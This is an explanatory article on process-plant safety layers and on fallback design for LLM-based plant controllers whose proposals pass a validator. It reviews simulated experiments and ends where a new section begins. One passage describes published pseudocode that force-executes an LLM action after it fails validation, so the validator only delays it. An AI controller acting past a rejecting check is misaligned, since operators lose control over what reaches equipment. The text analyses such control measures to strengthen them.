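# Fallback and emergency shutdown when an AI plant controller finds no validated action

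## How a process plant is protected, and where an AI controller fits

A process plant, such as a refinery or chemical works, turns raw materials into products by heating, mixing, reacting and separating them in vessels joined by pipes. Automatic control keeps temperatures, pressures, levels and flows near their targets, and separate safety equipment stops the process when one of them strays too far. Human operators form a layer between the two, dealing with broken pumps, stuck valves and other problems the automation cannot handle.

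In the last few years researchers have tried to give part of the operators' work to an AI controller, which is software that uses a learned model, often a large language model (LLM), to choose or propose actions for a plant. Because the model can propose something useless or harmful, a further check, called the validator, accepts or rejects each proposal before it reaches the plant. If the validator rejects every proposal until the AI controller reaches its attempt limit, which is the number of proposals or the time its designers allow, a fallback must take over or stay in charge. Depending on the design, the fallback may be an emergency shutdown, a simpler controller, a human, or the existing automation carrying on alone.

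Much of that automation predates LLMs by decades. Engineers designed it on the assumption that it would rarely have to act, and an AI controller can make that assumption false even without moving a valve.

### A cooling failure, layer by layer

One example is a stirred reactor, a closed tank in which a liquid reacts and gives off heat. Steam warms the liquid until the reaction starts, and from then on cooling water has to carry the heat away. The hotter the liquid gets, the faster it reacts and heats itself, which is how a runaway begins. The HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes heat-producing reactions as particularly demanding to control because losing one utility can be enough to create a hazard. In this example, the cooling-water pump stops.

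The basic process control system (BPCS), the plant's ordinary automatic control, responds first. One of its loops compares the reactor temperature with a setpoint, the target value it tries to hold, and adjusts the cooling-water valve based on how large the gap is and how long it has lasted. Such loops handle small disturbances well. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulated a reactor feeding a distillation column and made the column's cooling water 3 K too warm. The loop opened the valve from about 60 to 69 percent, and the column pressure moved by at most 0.011 bar. But if the reactor's cooling-water pump fails, the loop opens the valve all the way, no water comes through, and the reactor temperature keeps rising. Engineers call a loop in this condition saturated.

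An alarm sounds at a set temperature. It gives an operator the chance to notice that the flow has stopped, work out why, and start the spare pump. Neither the alarm nor acknowledging it changes the process. HSE assumes that, in a well-designed system, the operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce this to one in a hundred, the lowest failure rate HSE allows anyone to claim.

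If the temperature still rises past a higher limit, the safety instrumented system (SIS) acts. The SIS is a separate set of sensors, logic, and valves or switches that brings the plant to a safe state, the condition that a protective action aims to reach and hold. Here it would cut off the feed and the steam and open an emergency cooling supply. Each such protective task is a safety instrumented function (SIF). A demand is an event in which a SIF has to act, and a trip is the moment it acts. A trip that ends production is a plant stop.

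The SIS usually has a purely mechanical backup, such as a relief valve or a bursting disc, a thin sheet that gives way at a known pressure. In *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) describe this arrangement for a flare drum, a vessel that collects gas on its way to the flare. The mechanical device is set to a slightly higher pressure than the SIF, so it opens only when the SIF has failed.

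### Inside a safety function

Every SIF has three parts in series, all of which must work: a sensor, a logic unit that compares the reading with the limit, and a final element, usually a valve or a switch, that carries out the physical action. In a worked example, Lundteigen and colleagues assume hidden dangerous failure rates of 1 per million hours for the sensor, 0.1 for the logic unit and 3 for the valve. They call these numbers hypothetical but close to handbook values. The valve accounts for nearly three quarters of the total, which fits HSE's remark that actuators are frequently the least reliable part of a trip.

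With only one sensor, a hidden fault disables the function, and a false reading stops the plant unnecessarily. Many functions therefore use three sensors and trip when any two read past the trip limit, so one bad sensor can neither block a trip nor cause one.

A typical shutdown valve needs air pressure or electric power to stay open, and a spring closes it as soon as that supply is lost. NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, uses this valve in its teaching as an example of fail-safe design. Springs can shut off the reactor's feed and steam, but they can't cool it. Emergency cooling, which HSE calls an active measure, needs water and probably power for as long as the danger lasts, so those supplies are also part of the safety function.

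A trip should also persist, and HSE advises against trips that reset themselves unless somebody has justified it. In the simulated plant of Vyas and Mercangöz, one SIF stops the reactor's heating and starts emergency cooling at 348 K. It stays latched until the temperature has fallen below 345 K and an explicit reset request has arrived. The 3 K gap prevents the function from switching on and off around its limit. The reset request matters because if our reactor restarted by itself with the pump still not working, it would heat up and trip again, perhaps many times, placing a new demand on the safety function each time.

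### How engineers grade reliability

Most of the failures that worry safety engineers stay hidden until the safety function is needed. A shutdown valve that has seized open, for example, looks normal until it has to close. The usual measure of this risk is the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the average chance that a safety function fails when the plant needs it. A safety integrity level (SIL) grades how reliably the function must work, on a scale from 1 to 4. Under the international standards IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, each SIL corresponds to a band of PFD if demands come no more than once a year. Above that rate, the bands most often used are based on dangerous failures per hour.

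| SIL | PFD, at most one demand a year | Dangerous failures per hour, more frequent demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |

Where does a PFD come from? Plants find silent failures with proof tests, in which technicians make the function act and check that it does. Let λ be the rate of hidden dangerous failures and T the time between tests. If the function worked at the last test, the chance that it has failed by a time t later is 1 − exp(−λt), which is very nearly λt as long as λt is small. The chance therefore climbs in a straight line, from zero just after one test to about λT just before the next, and its average is half the final value:

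PFD ≈ (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive the formula this way, assuming that failures occur at a constant rate and that each test returns the function to as-new condition. They also interpret the PFD as the fraction of time the function is out of action. A PFD of 0.01 then means that the reactor runs without this protection for an average of about 88 hours a year, and nobody knows. Because the definition doesn't include a demand rate, a function has the same PFD whether it is needed once a decade or once a week.

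When a function has several parts, their contributions add up. The sensor, logic and valve from the white paper together have 4.1 hidden failures per million hours, or 0.036 a year. With one test a year, the PFD is about 0.018, which falls within SIL 1.

### Why the layers must be independent

Voting among sensors lowers the PFD, but failures that hit all the sensors at once limit the gain. One sensor with one hidden failure per million hours and a yearly test has a PFD of 0.0044. Three such sensors, with any two able to trip the plant, have a PFD of (λT)², or about 0.00008, if they fail independently, which is more than fifty times lower. But some failures affect all three, for instance when the same deposit blocks every connection or one technician miscalibrates every sensor. Lundteigen and Rausand work through a case where a tenth of the failures are shared. Those failures make up about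 87 percent of the remaining PFD, which is then only roughly nine times lower than a single sensor's.

The same reasoning applies between layers. We trust a stack of layers because multiplying their small failure probabilities gives a much smaller one, but this calculation is invalid if the layers share a component. Suppose the operator misses one cooling failure in ten and the SIF fails on one demand in a hundred. If the two are independent, both fail together once in a thousand cooling failures. If the operator's alarm and the SIF share a temperature transmitter with a PFD of 0.0044, both fail together more than four times in a thousand, however alert the operator and however good the valve.

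HSE asks designers to consider whether two layers share sensors, wiring, logic, actuators, power, air, location or maintenance, and to account for anything they do share. For example, a storage tank in Lundteigen and Rausand's slides has one level transmitter, logic unit and valve for filling, and a separate set for stopping an overfill. In the reactor, the obvious mistake would be to feed the emergency cooling line from the pump that has just stopped. Other shared parts are harder to see. *When the Process Hazard Is the Network*, a cybersecurity consultant's article in Chemical Processing, warns that layers that look separate on the plant's drawings may run over one digital pathway, where a single misconfiguration can affect several of them. The author has a service to sell, but the warning is relevant to anyone planning to connect an AI controller to the control network.

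Research simulators tend to assume that safety sensors are accurate, although real ones drift and clog too. In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated plant, the safety instrumented functions (SIFs) use the true process state, so they are unaffected when a fault makes the basic process control system (BPCS) read the reactor pressure 1.2 bar too low.

### How much time there is

A protective action must come in time to prevent the hazardous event. *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, follows IEC 61508 in defining process safety time as the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that would occur if the safety function did not act. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) measures this period from the trip point instead, since it may be impossible to know when the original failure happened.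 A common rule of thumb is that a safety function should finish its work within half the process safety time.

Whether the rule makes sense can depend on when the process safety time starts. Suppose our reactor reaches its trip temperature 12 minutes after the pump stops and would burst at 20 minutes. The process safety time is 20 minutes if counted from the failure, so the function is allowed 10. A function that took 10 minutes to respond after the trip would finish at minute 22, after the reactor had burst. The process safety time is 8 minutes if counted from the trip point, so the function is allowed 4, which leaves a margin of 4 minutes. Dearden wants that margin because valves stick and sensors slow down as deposits build up. The rule leaves room for the response time to grow by about 7 percent a year for ten years.

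An AI controller has at most the first 12 minutes of this timeline to act usefully, and some of that time passes before the problem shows up in the measurements. OperAItor's monitoring then triggers a decision only after three consecutive abnormal samples, taken half a minute apart. A new action also takes time to work, so a spare pump started at minute 11 may not cool the reactor before minute 12. A limit on the number of proposals, with no time limit, could easily let the controller keep trying past the trip.

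### The work left to operators, and the AI controller's place in it

The BPCS keeps the process at its targets, and the SIS shuts equipment down. Neither decides how to respond to a fault such as a broken pump, which Vyas and Mercangöz describe as the operator's job. A failed pump may call for starting the standby pump, a fouled heat exchanger for lowering production, and a stuck valve for running the unit differently. Even when the diagnosis is correct, whether to start the standby pump depends on its availability, what the procedures permit, and what the rest of the plant is doing at the time.

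Engineers can program responses to the faults they foresee, and operators handle the rest. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, describe how operators read alarms, procedures, piping diagrams and trends together, then look for a way to reach a safe operating mode without a shutdown. LLMs look attractive for this job largely because much of that material is text and drawings.

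The AI controller in these designs therefore sits above the BPCS, at about the same level as the operator. In *OperAItor*, the AI controller can change the setpoint of any of eight control loops within a permitted range, change the production rate, start a standby pump, request an auxiliary operation such as emergency cooling, or do nothing. It can also request the reset of a latched SIF once the reset condition holds, unless the SIF has stopped the plant. It cannot retune the loops, set a valve position directly, move a trip limit or bypass a SIF. *From Detection to Action* (2026), which describes another system of LLM agents for fault recovery, likewise states that the LLM is not meant to replace regulatory control or safety validation.

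OperAItor applies commands in a fixed order of authority. The BPCS calculates a value for each valve. The AI controller's accepted requests modify that value, for example through a new setpoint. Any active SIF then overrides the result. Finally, the equipment carries out the command as far as it physically can. If the hydrogen vent can open to only a fifth of its range, it will open only that far even when a SIF correctly commands it fully open. This order keeps an AI controller from overruling the safety system, but the controller can still steer the plant into the safety system's limits.

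The validator is there to prevent that. A command is executable if the interface can accept it, but it is validated only if it has also passed some further test. In OperAItor, for example, raising the reactor setpoint to 339 K is executable because the loop exists and its permitted range is 325 to 340 K, but it is clearly wrong when the reactor is already too hot. Vyas, Gill and colleagues divide the tests into symbolic checks, which use explicit rules and conditions, and simulation-based checks. A simulation-based check may try the action first on a digital twin, a simulation kept in step with the plant. Validation gives assurance only about what the test covers. The simulation in OperAItor looks 30 minutes ahead, and Vyas and Mercangöz say explicitly that it guarantees nothing beyond that.

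Validators can also reject an action that would have worked. Rejection is sometimes the safe choice, but it does not make up for the failed cooling pump. In most of OperAItor's configurations, when the controller runs out of attempts, it sends no new command and the existing layers continue to operate. If the loop is saturated and no operator intervenes, the temperature rises until the SIS trips. This places another demand on the safety system even though the AI controller followed its own rules.

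### What happens to a backstop in regular use

How much does one more demand matter? Take a SIF with a PFD of 0.01 and one proof test a year. Since PFD is λT/2, its rate of hidden dangerous failures is about 0.02 a year, or one in fifty years. Its designers expected one demand in ten years. That is close to the most optimistic figure that HSE lets anyone claim for an ordinary control system, 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, which is one in about eleven years. The hazardous event happens when a demand meets a failed function, so its frequency is

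0.1 demands a year × 0.01 = 0.001 a year,

or once in a thousand years.

Now add an AI controller that reaches its attempt limit once a month, and let each of those occasions end in a demand. The same multiplication gives 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 a year. This cannot be right. The function fails only 0.02 times a year, and a hazard that requires the function to have failed cannot happen six times as often as the failure itself. King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, points out this mistake and gives a formula for a single-channel function that avoids it, with D for the demand rate:

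H = λ (1 − exp(−DT/2))

Hidden failures begin at rate λ, and each would last half a test interval on average before the next proof test found it. The expression in brackets is the chance that a demand arrives within that time. When demands are rare, the test nearly always finds the failure first, and the formula reduces to D × λT/2, the usual product of demand rate and PFD. As demands become frequent, H levels off at λ because a demand nearly always arrives before the test. The International Electrotechnical Commission's technical report *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* (2022) plots the hazard rate with an equation of the same kind, named after Henley and Kumamoto.

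| Demands a year | Demand rate × PFD | King's formula (hazardous events a year) | Multiple of the design case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00098 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0079 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.017 | 18 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 0.020 | 20 |

With monthly demands, the hazardous event goes from once in a thousand years to about once in fifty. (King's formula assumes every failure has the average time left to run. Averaging over all the possible times gives 0.018 instead of 0.020, so the increase is still about twentyfold.) Going from one demand in ten years to one a year multiplies the hazard by eight, and going from there to one a month multiplies it by a further two and a half. Even an AI controller that fails only once a year would therefore remove most of the protection.

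The SIF itself is unchanged, with the same valve, yearly test and PFD. Its grade is also the same, because 0.02 failures a year is about 2.3 per million hours, which falls in the SIL 1 band for frequent demands, just as a PFD of 0.01 falls in the SIL 1 band for rare ones. But a SIF sized for rare use provides less protection when it is used routinely, and inspecting the SIF will not reveal this.

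More frequent testing is not much of a remedy either. Under King's formula, bringing the hazard back to 0.001 a year at twelve demands a year requires a proof test about every three days. Lundteigen and colleagues reach similar numbers for their flare drum, up to 359 tests a year, and call such a schedule unrealistic, partly because testing wears out the equipment. The alternative is a more reliable safety function, with a failure rate near 0.001 a year, which is SIL 2. At that level, the standard requires hardware that can tolerate a fault if demands are frequent, whereas a single channel may be enough if they are rare.

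The monthly figure is pessimistic, because often, when the controller reaches its attempt limit, an operator will start the spare pump and there will be no demand on the shutdown system. An AI controller that resolves faults operators used to miss would also lower the demand rate, and with it the hazard. The result depends strongly on the net change in the demand rate. If a plant has one serious fault a month, and its AI controller resolves nine out of ten while the rest all end in a trip, there are 1.2 demands a year and the hazard is about nine times the design figure.

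Redundancy also softens the result. If a single-channel function has failed, the demand that reveals the failure ends in an accident. With two channels, one can still trip the plant, and the trip can reveal that the other had failed. Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015) simulated such systems in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode* and found that the standard PFD formula becomes far too pessimistic as demands grow more frequent, because the demands start to serve as tests. This holds only if staff record each demand and check every component afterwards. If they just restart the plant, the trip still wears the components but doesn't show which ones have failed.

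In King's case study, the designers of a flare drum assumed that demands on its high-pressure SIF would be rare, but the operations team estimated about 22 a year. Because two mechanical devices, including a bursting disc, backed up the SIF, SIL 1 was still sufficient. The low-demand formula would have called for SIL 2, at extra cost. A design can therefore tolerate frequent demands if it allows for them. The designers learned the demand rate in time by asking people who had run similar plants for years, but nobody has that experience with a new AI controller.

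HSE's guidance says that a control system's failures should not place a rate of demand on the protective system that it was not designed for. It also says that using a learning system for direct process control should count as novel and needs its own risk assessment. But *The Unverifiable Demand Rate*, a white paper from the safety certification company exida, argues that the process industries cannot verify a demand rate before a plant runs. It calculates that a wrong estimate can push the hazard past its tolerable limit by nearly a factor of ten, even when the safety instrumented function (SIF) meets its nominal specification. For an AI controller, the estimate has to include how often the validator will reject every proposed action and what the plant does next.

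## The mixing-module experiments: what happens after the last failed attempt

Some published evidence exists on both points, mostly from two collaborating groups, one at Imperial College London and one at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg. Their experiments measure fairly well how often an LLM finds an acceptable action. They provide much less evidence about what the plant does when the LLM finds none, because the early tests handled the last failed attempt differently from the design they were meant to represent.

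### Splitting up an operator's work

*Leveraging LLM Agents and Digital Twins for Fault Handling in Process Plants* (Gill, Vyas and colleagues, 2025) divides fault handling into monitoring, action, simulation, validation and reprompting. When the monitoring step detects abnormal readings, the action step prompts an LLM for a correction, the simulation step tests it on a digital twin, and the validation step accepts or rejects the result. After a rejection, the reprompting step gives an LLM the reason and prompts it for a better correction. Vyas and Mercangöz earlier proposed a simpler version with an operator, a validator and a reprompter in *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models*.

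Gill and colleagues call every step except the simulation an agent, but only two of these four agents, action and reprompting, used an LLM in their tests. The validator was an ordinary script with fixed rules, so a persuasive explanation from the LLM could not change its result.

The design also requires an attempt limit, here a maximum search time, after which a human or a predefined safety mechanism has to step in.

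### One pass with a clogged pipe

The test plant was a mixing module in which a central pump emptied three tanks, one after another, into a fourth, with eight valves directing the liquid. The plant and its digital twin were both simulations. The fault was a clogged pipe, which slowed the flow, and the remedy was to run the pump harder.

Suppose the second tank is emptying too slowly. The program collects the tank levels, pressures, flow rate, and valve and pump settings. It puts them into a prompt that also describes the LLM's task, how the plant works and the answer format. The LLM returns a list of commands, such as closing a particular valve or raising the pump power. The program applies them to the digital twin, and the validation script checks the valve actions and pump power against its rules. If the list passes, the program sends it to the plant. Otherwise, the reprompting LLM receives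 the flagged problems and writes a new list. The cycle repeats until the fourth tank reaches its target level.

Gill and colleagues set the LLM's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer. A retry can therefore succeed only if the prompt changes, usually to include the reason for the rejection. The number of attempts worth allowing depends largely on the quality of that feedback.

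It is less clear how much of the diagnosis the LLM did. According to the paper's text, the LLM had to detect the clog from the sensor values, but the pseudocode lists the fault type among the inputs to the action step.

The researchers described the plant to the LLM in plain text, as source code in Modelica (a language for simulating physical systems), and as a state machine with a piping drawing. A state machine is a map of a plant's operating modes and the permitted moves between them. A full run required 15 correct actions. The last column shows the number of tokens, the word fragments an LLM reads and writes, which determines much of the cost.

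| Model | Plant description | Correct actions, of 15 | Missed pump actions | Wrong valve actions | Reprompts | Tokens (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Text | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o | Modelica code | 12 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 81.4 |
| GPT-4o | State machine and drawing | 14 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 27.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Text | 13 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 33.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Modelica code | 12 | 3 | 2 | 10 | 113.0 |
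| GPT-4o-mini | State machine and drawing | 13 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 40.5 |

All eleven missed actions concerned the pump. Running the pump harder was the remedy for the clog, so the LLMs mostly kept up the routine valve sequence but made mistakes in the part that dealt with the fault. Each row seems to be a single run, because Gill and colleagues relied on zero temperature to reduce the need for repeats. A difference between 13 and 14 therefore means little. The extra reprompts with Modelica code are more convincing, since both models needed them. Both models were far behind the best available by late 2026, and I expect a current one to make fewer of these mistakes.

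With the text description, GPT-4o scored 15 out of 15 but still needed one reprompt, so the counts apparently include only actions that reached the plant, not rejected proposals. If so, when GPT-4o worked from Modelica code, the plant ran three times without the pump action it needed. The published counts don't show whether the validator accepted an incomplete list or the loop ran out of attempts and went ahead anyway.

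### The stated fallback and the one in the pseudocode

The controller may execute an action that failed validation. In the text, Gill and colleagues hand control to a safety system when no valid action is found after a set number of iterations, and this system carries out an emergency protocol such as a shutdown or manual intervention. The pseudocode has no such handover. When an action fails validation, the program reprompts if attempts remain and otherwise passes the current action to the plant, on a line labelled as forced execution and as the fallback.

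This means the validator only delays a failed action and does not block it. The plant receives the latest action to fail the check, which may be no better than the earlier ones. In a plant with a BPCS and an SIS, those layers would still stand between the bad action and an accident, but the AI controller would be placing extra demands on them just when it was least able to find a valid action.

Forcing the action did no harm here because the plant was simulated. The experiment tested whether an LLM can generate useful corrective actions, and stopping the first time the limit was reached would have lost the remaining steps. Forcing the action lets the run continue and still counts the mistake in the score, which is reasonable for testing action generation. But the results provide no evidence that the handover works, and the design's safety depends on it. Gill and colleagues put their implementation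 on GitHub, and anyone who adapts it to real equipment should look first at the branch that forces the action.

### The same gap with state machines and heaters

In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) describe a similar loop with a safety override. Once the attempts run out, a conservative fallback policy or a human operator is supposed to take control. They tested the loop on two tasks, both without the override.

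The first task was to find a route through a state machine from a faulty mode to normal operation. An ordinary search algorithm can do this, but Vyas and Mercangöz wanted to see whether an LLM could. They generated twenty random state machines of each size, from 4 states to 25, and allowed up to five rounds of correction. After that, the program kept the last path even if it was invalid.

This rule never mattered for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, because both always found a valid path within the five rounds. It mattered a great deal for Llama 3.2, a small open model with 3 billion parameters. On the largest state machines, its initial path was valid in 5 cases out of 20, and five rounds of correction raised that to only 6, leaving the program with an invalid path in the other 14. The reprompts included an instruction to avoid paths already tried, but most of the failed retries repeated one of those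 paths.

The other task used hardware with two small heaters, one of them under a fan that kept cooling it. The LLM had to hold their average temperature at a target by choosing each heater's power for the next 30 seconds. One check tested whether the average would move closer to the target, and another tested whether the powers were within the permitted range of 0 to 0.3 watts. After a fixed number of rounds, the program applied the best action available.

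Taking the best proposal is better than taking the last, but even the best proposal can be worse than doing nothing. In one OperAItor configuration, Vyas and Mercangöz therefore also simulate taking no action, and they send an imperfect proposal only if it does better in simulation. Any such ranking also needs a reliable forecast. In the heater study, an LLM's prediction of a heater's temperature after 30 seconds was 3.3 K too high, although the heater warmed by less than 1 K.

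GPT-3.5's control was passable. On the hardware, its average error was 1.03 degrees, compared with 0.76 for a PID controller, the standard kind of feedback loop. On a digital twin, its average error was 0.62 degrees, about three times the PID controller's 0.21.

The decision times matter more for a fallback. On the hardware, decisions took 34 seconds on average, longer than the 30 seconds each was meant to cover, and 73 seconds at most. On the twin, they took 12 seconds on average, but the longest took 93.

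Vyas and Mercangöz attribute most of the difference to the plant's temperatures changing while the LLM generated a response. The heaters stayed on at the last commanded power, so each reprompt contained temperatures that no longer matched the LLM's predictions. The mismatch caused more reprompts, which gave the temperatures more time to drift. On the twin, the researchers paused the simulated heaters during each decision, which eliminated this feedback.

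A test with a paused plant will therefore tend to underestimate how often an AI controller reaches its attempt limit. OperAItor also freezes simulated time during decisions, so the same caution applies to it.

### The design a year later

By June 2026 the same researchers had tightened the rules. In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues write the loop out formally. Let x be the state of the plant, f what is known about the fault, K the stored plant knowledge, and h the record of earlier rejections. The LLM receives a prompt built from all four and returns a proposed action a. A validator outside the LLM then gives a verdict

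z = V(x, a, K, M),

where M is either a set of rules for how the plant can move between modes or a digital twin. The software applies a only if z is "accept". Otherwise it adds the reason for the rejection to h and asks again, until a fixed budget runs out and control passes to an engineered safety fallback.

This version has no way to execute a rejected action. Vyas and colleagues also state that the LLM never has the authority to execute actions, so it cannot overrule the fallback. They want a documented fallback for every action such a system can execute, and a log of each proposal with its verdict and outcome, before the system is moved to a more realistic environment.

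*From Detection to Action*, from the same month, sets a time limit. If no safe plan emerges before it expires, a safety system with a fail-safe strategy takes control. The validator is again ordinary code. It checks, among other things, whether the simulated plant stays within its limits, how long recovery takes, and whether the valves and pumps can move as fast as the plan requires.

These tests used the mixing module again, this time with a bypass pump and five possible faults. The monitoring step supplied the diagnosis, so the LLM no longer had to work out what was wrong. One LLM call then picked the next operating mode, and another picked the valves and pumps to switch on. Both calls used a structured database of plant knowledge.

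GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in all 60 runs without any corrections, and GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 51 of 60. These totals seem to include ten fault-free runs for each model, since five faults with ten runs each make only 50. On the faults alone, the scores are 50 of 50 and 41 of 50.

All nine failures came from two faults. With a degraded main pump, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 5 of 10 runs, and reprompting fixed only 44 percent of the runs that needed correction. The model correctly chose the bypass in the planning call, but in the action call it switched on the main pump as well. With a faulty sensor, the model succeeded in 6 of 10 runs, and reprompting fixed a third of those that needed correction. Here the model often chose the bypass in the planning call when the normal route still worked, and then carried out the mistaken plan accurately in the action call.

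In these runs, neither model omitted a required valve or pump. GPT-4o-mini's errors were all additions, whereas the 2025 errors were mostly omissions. A fallback has to handle both, since a missing pump command lets the original fault continue and an extra one can add a new problem to it.

### A reactor that did have a fallback

*From Detection to Action* also covers a simulated stirred-tank reactor, where the LLM adjusts the setpoints for temperature, level and inlet flow. The test allowed five reprompts, although the design calls for a time window. Once the LLM reached that limit, a deterministic fallback policy took over.

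| Fault | GPT-4.1-mini, successes of 10 | GPT-4o-mini, successes of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fouling of the cooling surface | 8 | 9 |
| Degraded outlet pump | 10 | 10 |
| Cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 | 4 |
| Total, of 30 | 28 | 23 |

When the cooling valve was stuck, GPT-4.1-mini always succeeded, typically after about two reprompts. GPT-4o-mini either succeeded on its first proposal or failed despite reprompting. *From Detection to Action* here distinguishes correctable errors from systematic ones. Feedback can fix a slip, but a model that fails to identify which component limits the plant may keep proposing plausible actions that cannot work.

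Such a recovery succeeds in the fouling case. Deposits gradually reduce heat transfer, the cooling valve opens fully, and the temperature still climbs past its nominal safety threshold. The LLM then lowers the inlet flow, which reduces production but also makes the reaction give off less heat, so the remaining cooling is enough. In a plant with its trip limit at that threshold, the SIS would have stopped the reactor before the lower flow took effect.

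Runs that ended in the fallback counted as failures, even if the reactor kept operating. This makes sense for a study of LLM decisions, because otherwise the LLM would get credit for a hard-coded controller's actions. But nine of the 60 runs failed, and the published scores omit what matters most for the handover, namely how hot the reactor became in those runs, whether it kept producing, and how long the fallback took to settle it.

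Another limit of the validator is that a digital twin can test an action only against faults that somebody has already modelled. If the fault is new, the twin may accept a harmful action, and the loop then ends in apparent success without reaching its attempt limit. Vyas and colleagues suggest comparing the plant's actual course with the predicted one when an action takes a while to unfold. A growing difference is also a good reason to invoke the fallback, however many attempts remain.

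### When should the controller give up?

The simplest limit is a maximum number of attempts. It caps the computation, and the right number depends on how much computation each check needs. Comparing a proposed route with a state machine takes almost none, so Vyas and colleagues would allow many attempts there, and only a few where each check needs a simulation. The number of attempts is a poor guide to how long they take, though. In the heater study, a single decision on the hardware took from 11 to 73 seconds.

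A time limit follows the plant's needs more closely. The reactor in the earlier example reaches its trip temperature 12 minutes after the cooling pump stops. If monitoring confirms the fault at minute 3 and an orderly shutdown needs 4 minutes to stop the temperature rising, the AI controller must stop looking for an action by minute 8, which leaves it 5 minutes. At the speeds measured on the heater hardware, that is enough for eight average decisions or four of the longest. A fixed deadline is still crude, because a reactor that is already warm when the pump stops reaches its trip temperature sooner. A better rule would account for the plant's state.

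Vyas and colleagues' more interesting proposal is to limit repeated failures of the same kind instead of the total number of attempts. If the validator has rejected two plans because the cooling valve cannot deliver the required cooling, a third plan that requires more cooling is probably a waste of time. Llama's tendency to return to old paths and GPT-4o-mini's failures with the stuck valve are both consistent with this pattern. Stopping early in the stuck-valve runs would have lost no recoveries, since reprompting never produced one.

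With a better model, a rule that stops at the second rejection for the same reason could lose some successful runs. GPT-4.1-mini needed about two reprompts on average for the same fault. If its rejected proposals all failed for the same reason, the rule would have cut off many runs that went on to succeed. The size of the failure might show whether a model is stuck or getting closer, which the kind of failure alone can't. Vyas and colleagues already want the validator to report which limit a proposal would break, by how much, and with which actuator, so a controller could be allowed another attempt if the violation shrinks. They have not published a test of the idea.

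The exact wording of such a rule also matters. Suppose the validator sorts rejections into k kinds, and the controller must give up at the r-th rejection of any one kind. The controller can then fail at most k(r − 1) + 1 times, which is six with five kinds and a limit of two. If only consecutive repeats count, however, an LLM that alternates between two mistakes can continue indefinitely. Under either wording, a slow model could run out of time before it repeats a mistake, so the rule also needs a deadline.

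### Active and passive fallback

When the AI controller stops looking for a valid action, there are two broad ways to protect the plant. An active fallback starts a shutdown sequence, switches to a simpler controller, or calls an operator. In a passive fallback, the AI controller stops sending commands, the BPCS keeps running, and the SIS acts only if the process crosses a limit. The safety systems that Gill and colleagues describe in their text are active. OperAItor is passive in most configurations, since it sends nothing after four rejected proposals. Forced execution is neither, because the AI controller remains in control.

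In the reactor example, the choice of fallback determines what happens between minute 8 and minute 12. With a passive fallback, the temperature keeps rising and the SIS has to trip the plant. An active fallback begins an orderly shutdown at minute 8, and the SIS has to act only if that shutdown fails. An active fallback can therefore keep the AI controller's failures from becoming demands on the safety system, provided the shutdown runs through separate equipment.

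Some faults never reach a trip limit, and others clear up or an operator fixes them in the remaining minutes. A controller that shuts the plant down whenever it finds no validated action will stop production unnecessarily in these cases, and restarting a plant brings its own hazards. Passive fallback avoids those shutdowns, which is a good argument for it wherever faults develop slowly and operators are paying attention.

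A passive fallback is safe only if the SIS covers every hazard that the unresolved fault could cause and its designers allowed for the extra demands on it. Operators also need to know that the AI controller has stopped searching for an action. Without an alarm, they may assume that it is still searching or that it has found no action necessary.

The settings that the AI controller leaves behind are easier to overlook. Suppose it has lowered the inlet flow of a fouled reactor and then uses up its attempts on a second fault. The BPCS will hold the last setpoints it received. Keeping the low flow may be wrong for the new fault, but restoring the original flow would overheat the reactor, which can no longer remove that much heat. Neither keeping the last settings nor returning to normal is safe as a general rule, so engineers have to decide in advance what to do with each setpoint.

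An active fallback needs a planned destination, enough time to reach it, and a trigger that still works if the AI controller fails. The trigger is harder to design than it looks, because an attempt counter advances only when an attempt finishes. If a cloud service stops responding during the second proposal, the counter stays at one and the fallback never starts. Software frameworks for LLM agents offer timeouts and retries, which Vyas and Mercangöz list among their safeguards, but these usually run on the same computer as the agents and can freeze along with them.

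Engineers handle this problem in other control systems with a watchdog timer, a separate device that counts down and triggers the fallback at zero. A working controller keeps resetting the timer. If the controller crashes, hangs or loses its connection, the resets stop and the timer runs out. The signal to the plant should also fail safe, like the spring-closed valve. The AI controller keeps a permission signal on and turns it off when it gives up, so a broken cable also triggers the fallback.

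A watchdog timer catches only failures that stop the program from resetting it, so it can miss a fault where one routine keeps resetting the timer while another waits forever for the LLM. It is safer to start a second timer when the monitoring detects a fault, and to stop it only when an action is accepted or a handover is complete. After an accepted action, the timer should run again if the plant departs from the predicted course.

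If the fallback is a call to an operator, the call needs a deadline too, and the design has to include a next step for when nobody answers. Until a person acknowledges the call and has working controls, the plant is effectively in a passive fallback.

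## The OperAItor benchmark: 500 simulated runs behind eleven safety functions

*From Detection to Action* did not report what happened to its reactor after the fallback took over, and OperAItor partly fills that gap. Vyas and Mercangöz connected four LLMs to a simulated plant with its ordinary control, alarms and safety functions running, and counted how often the plant stopped.

### The plant and its faults

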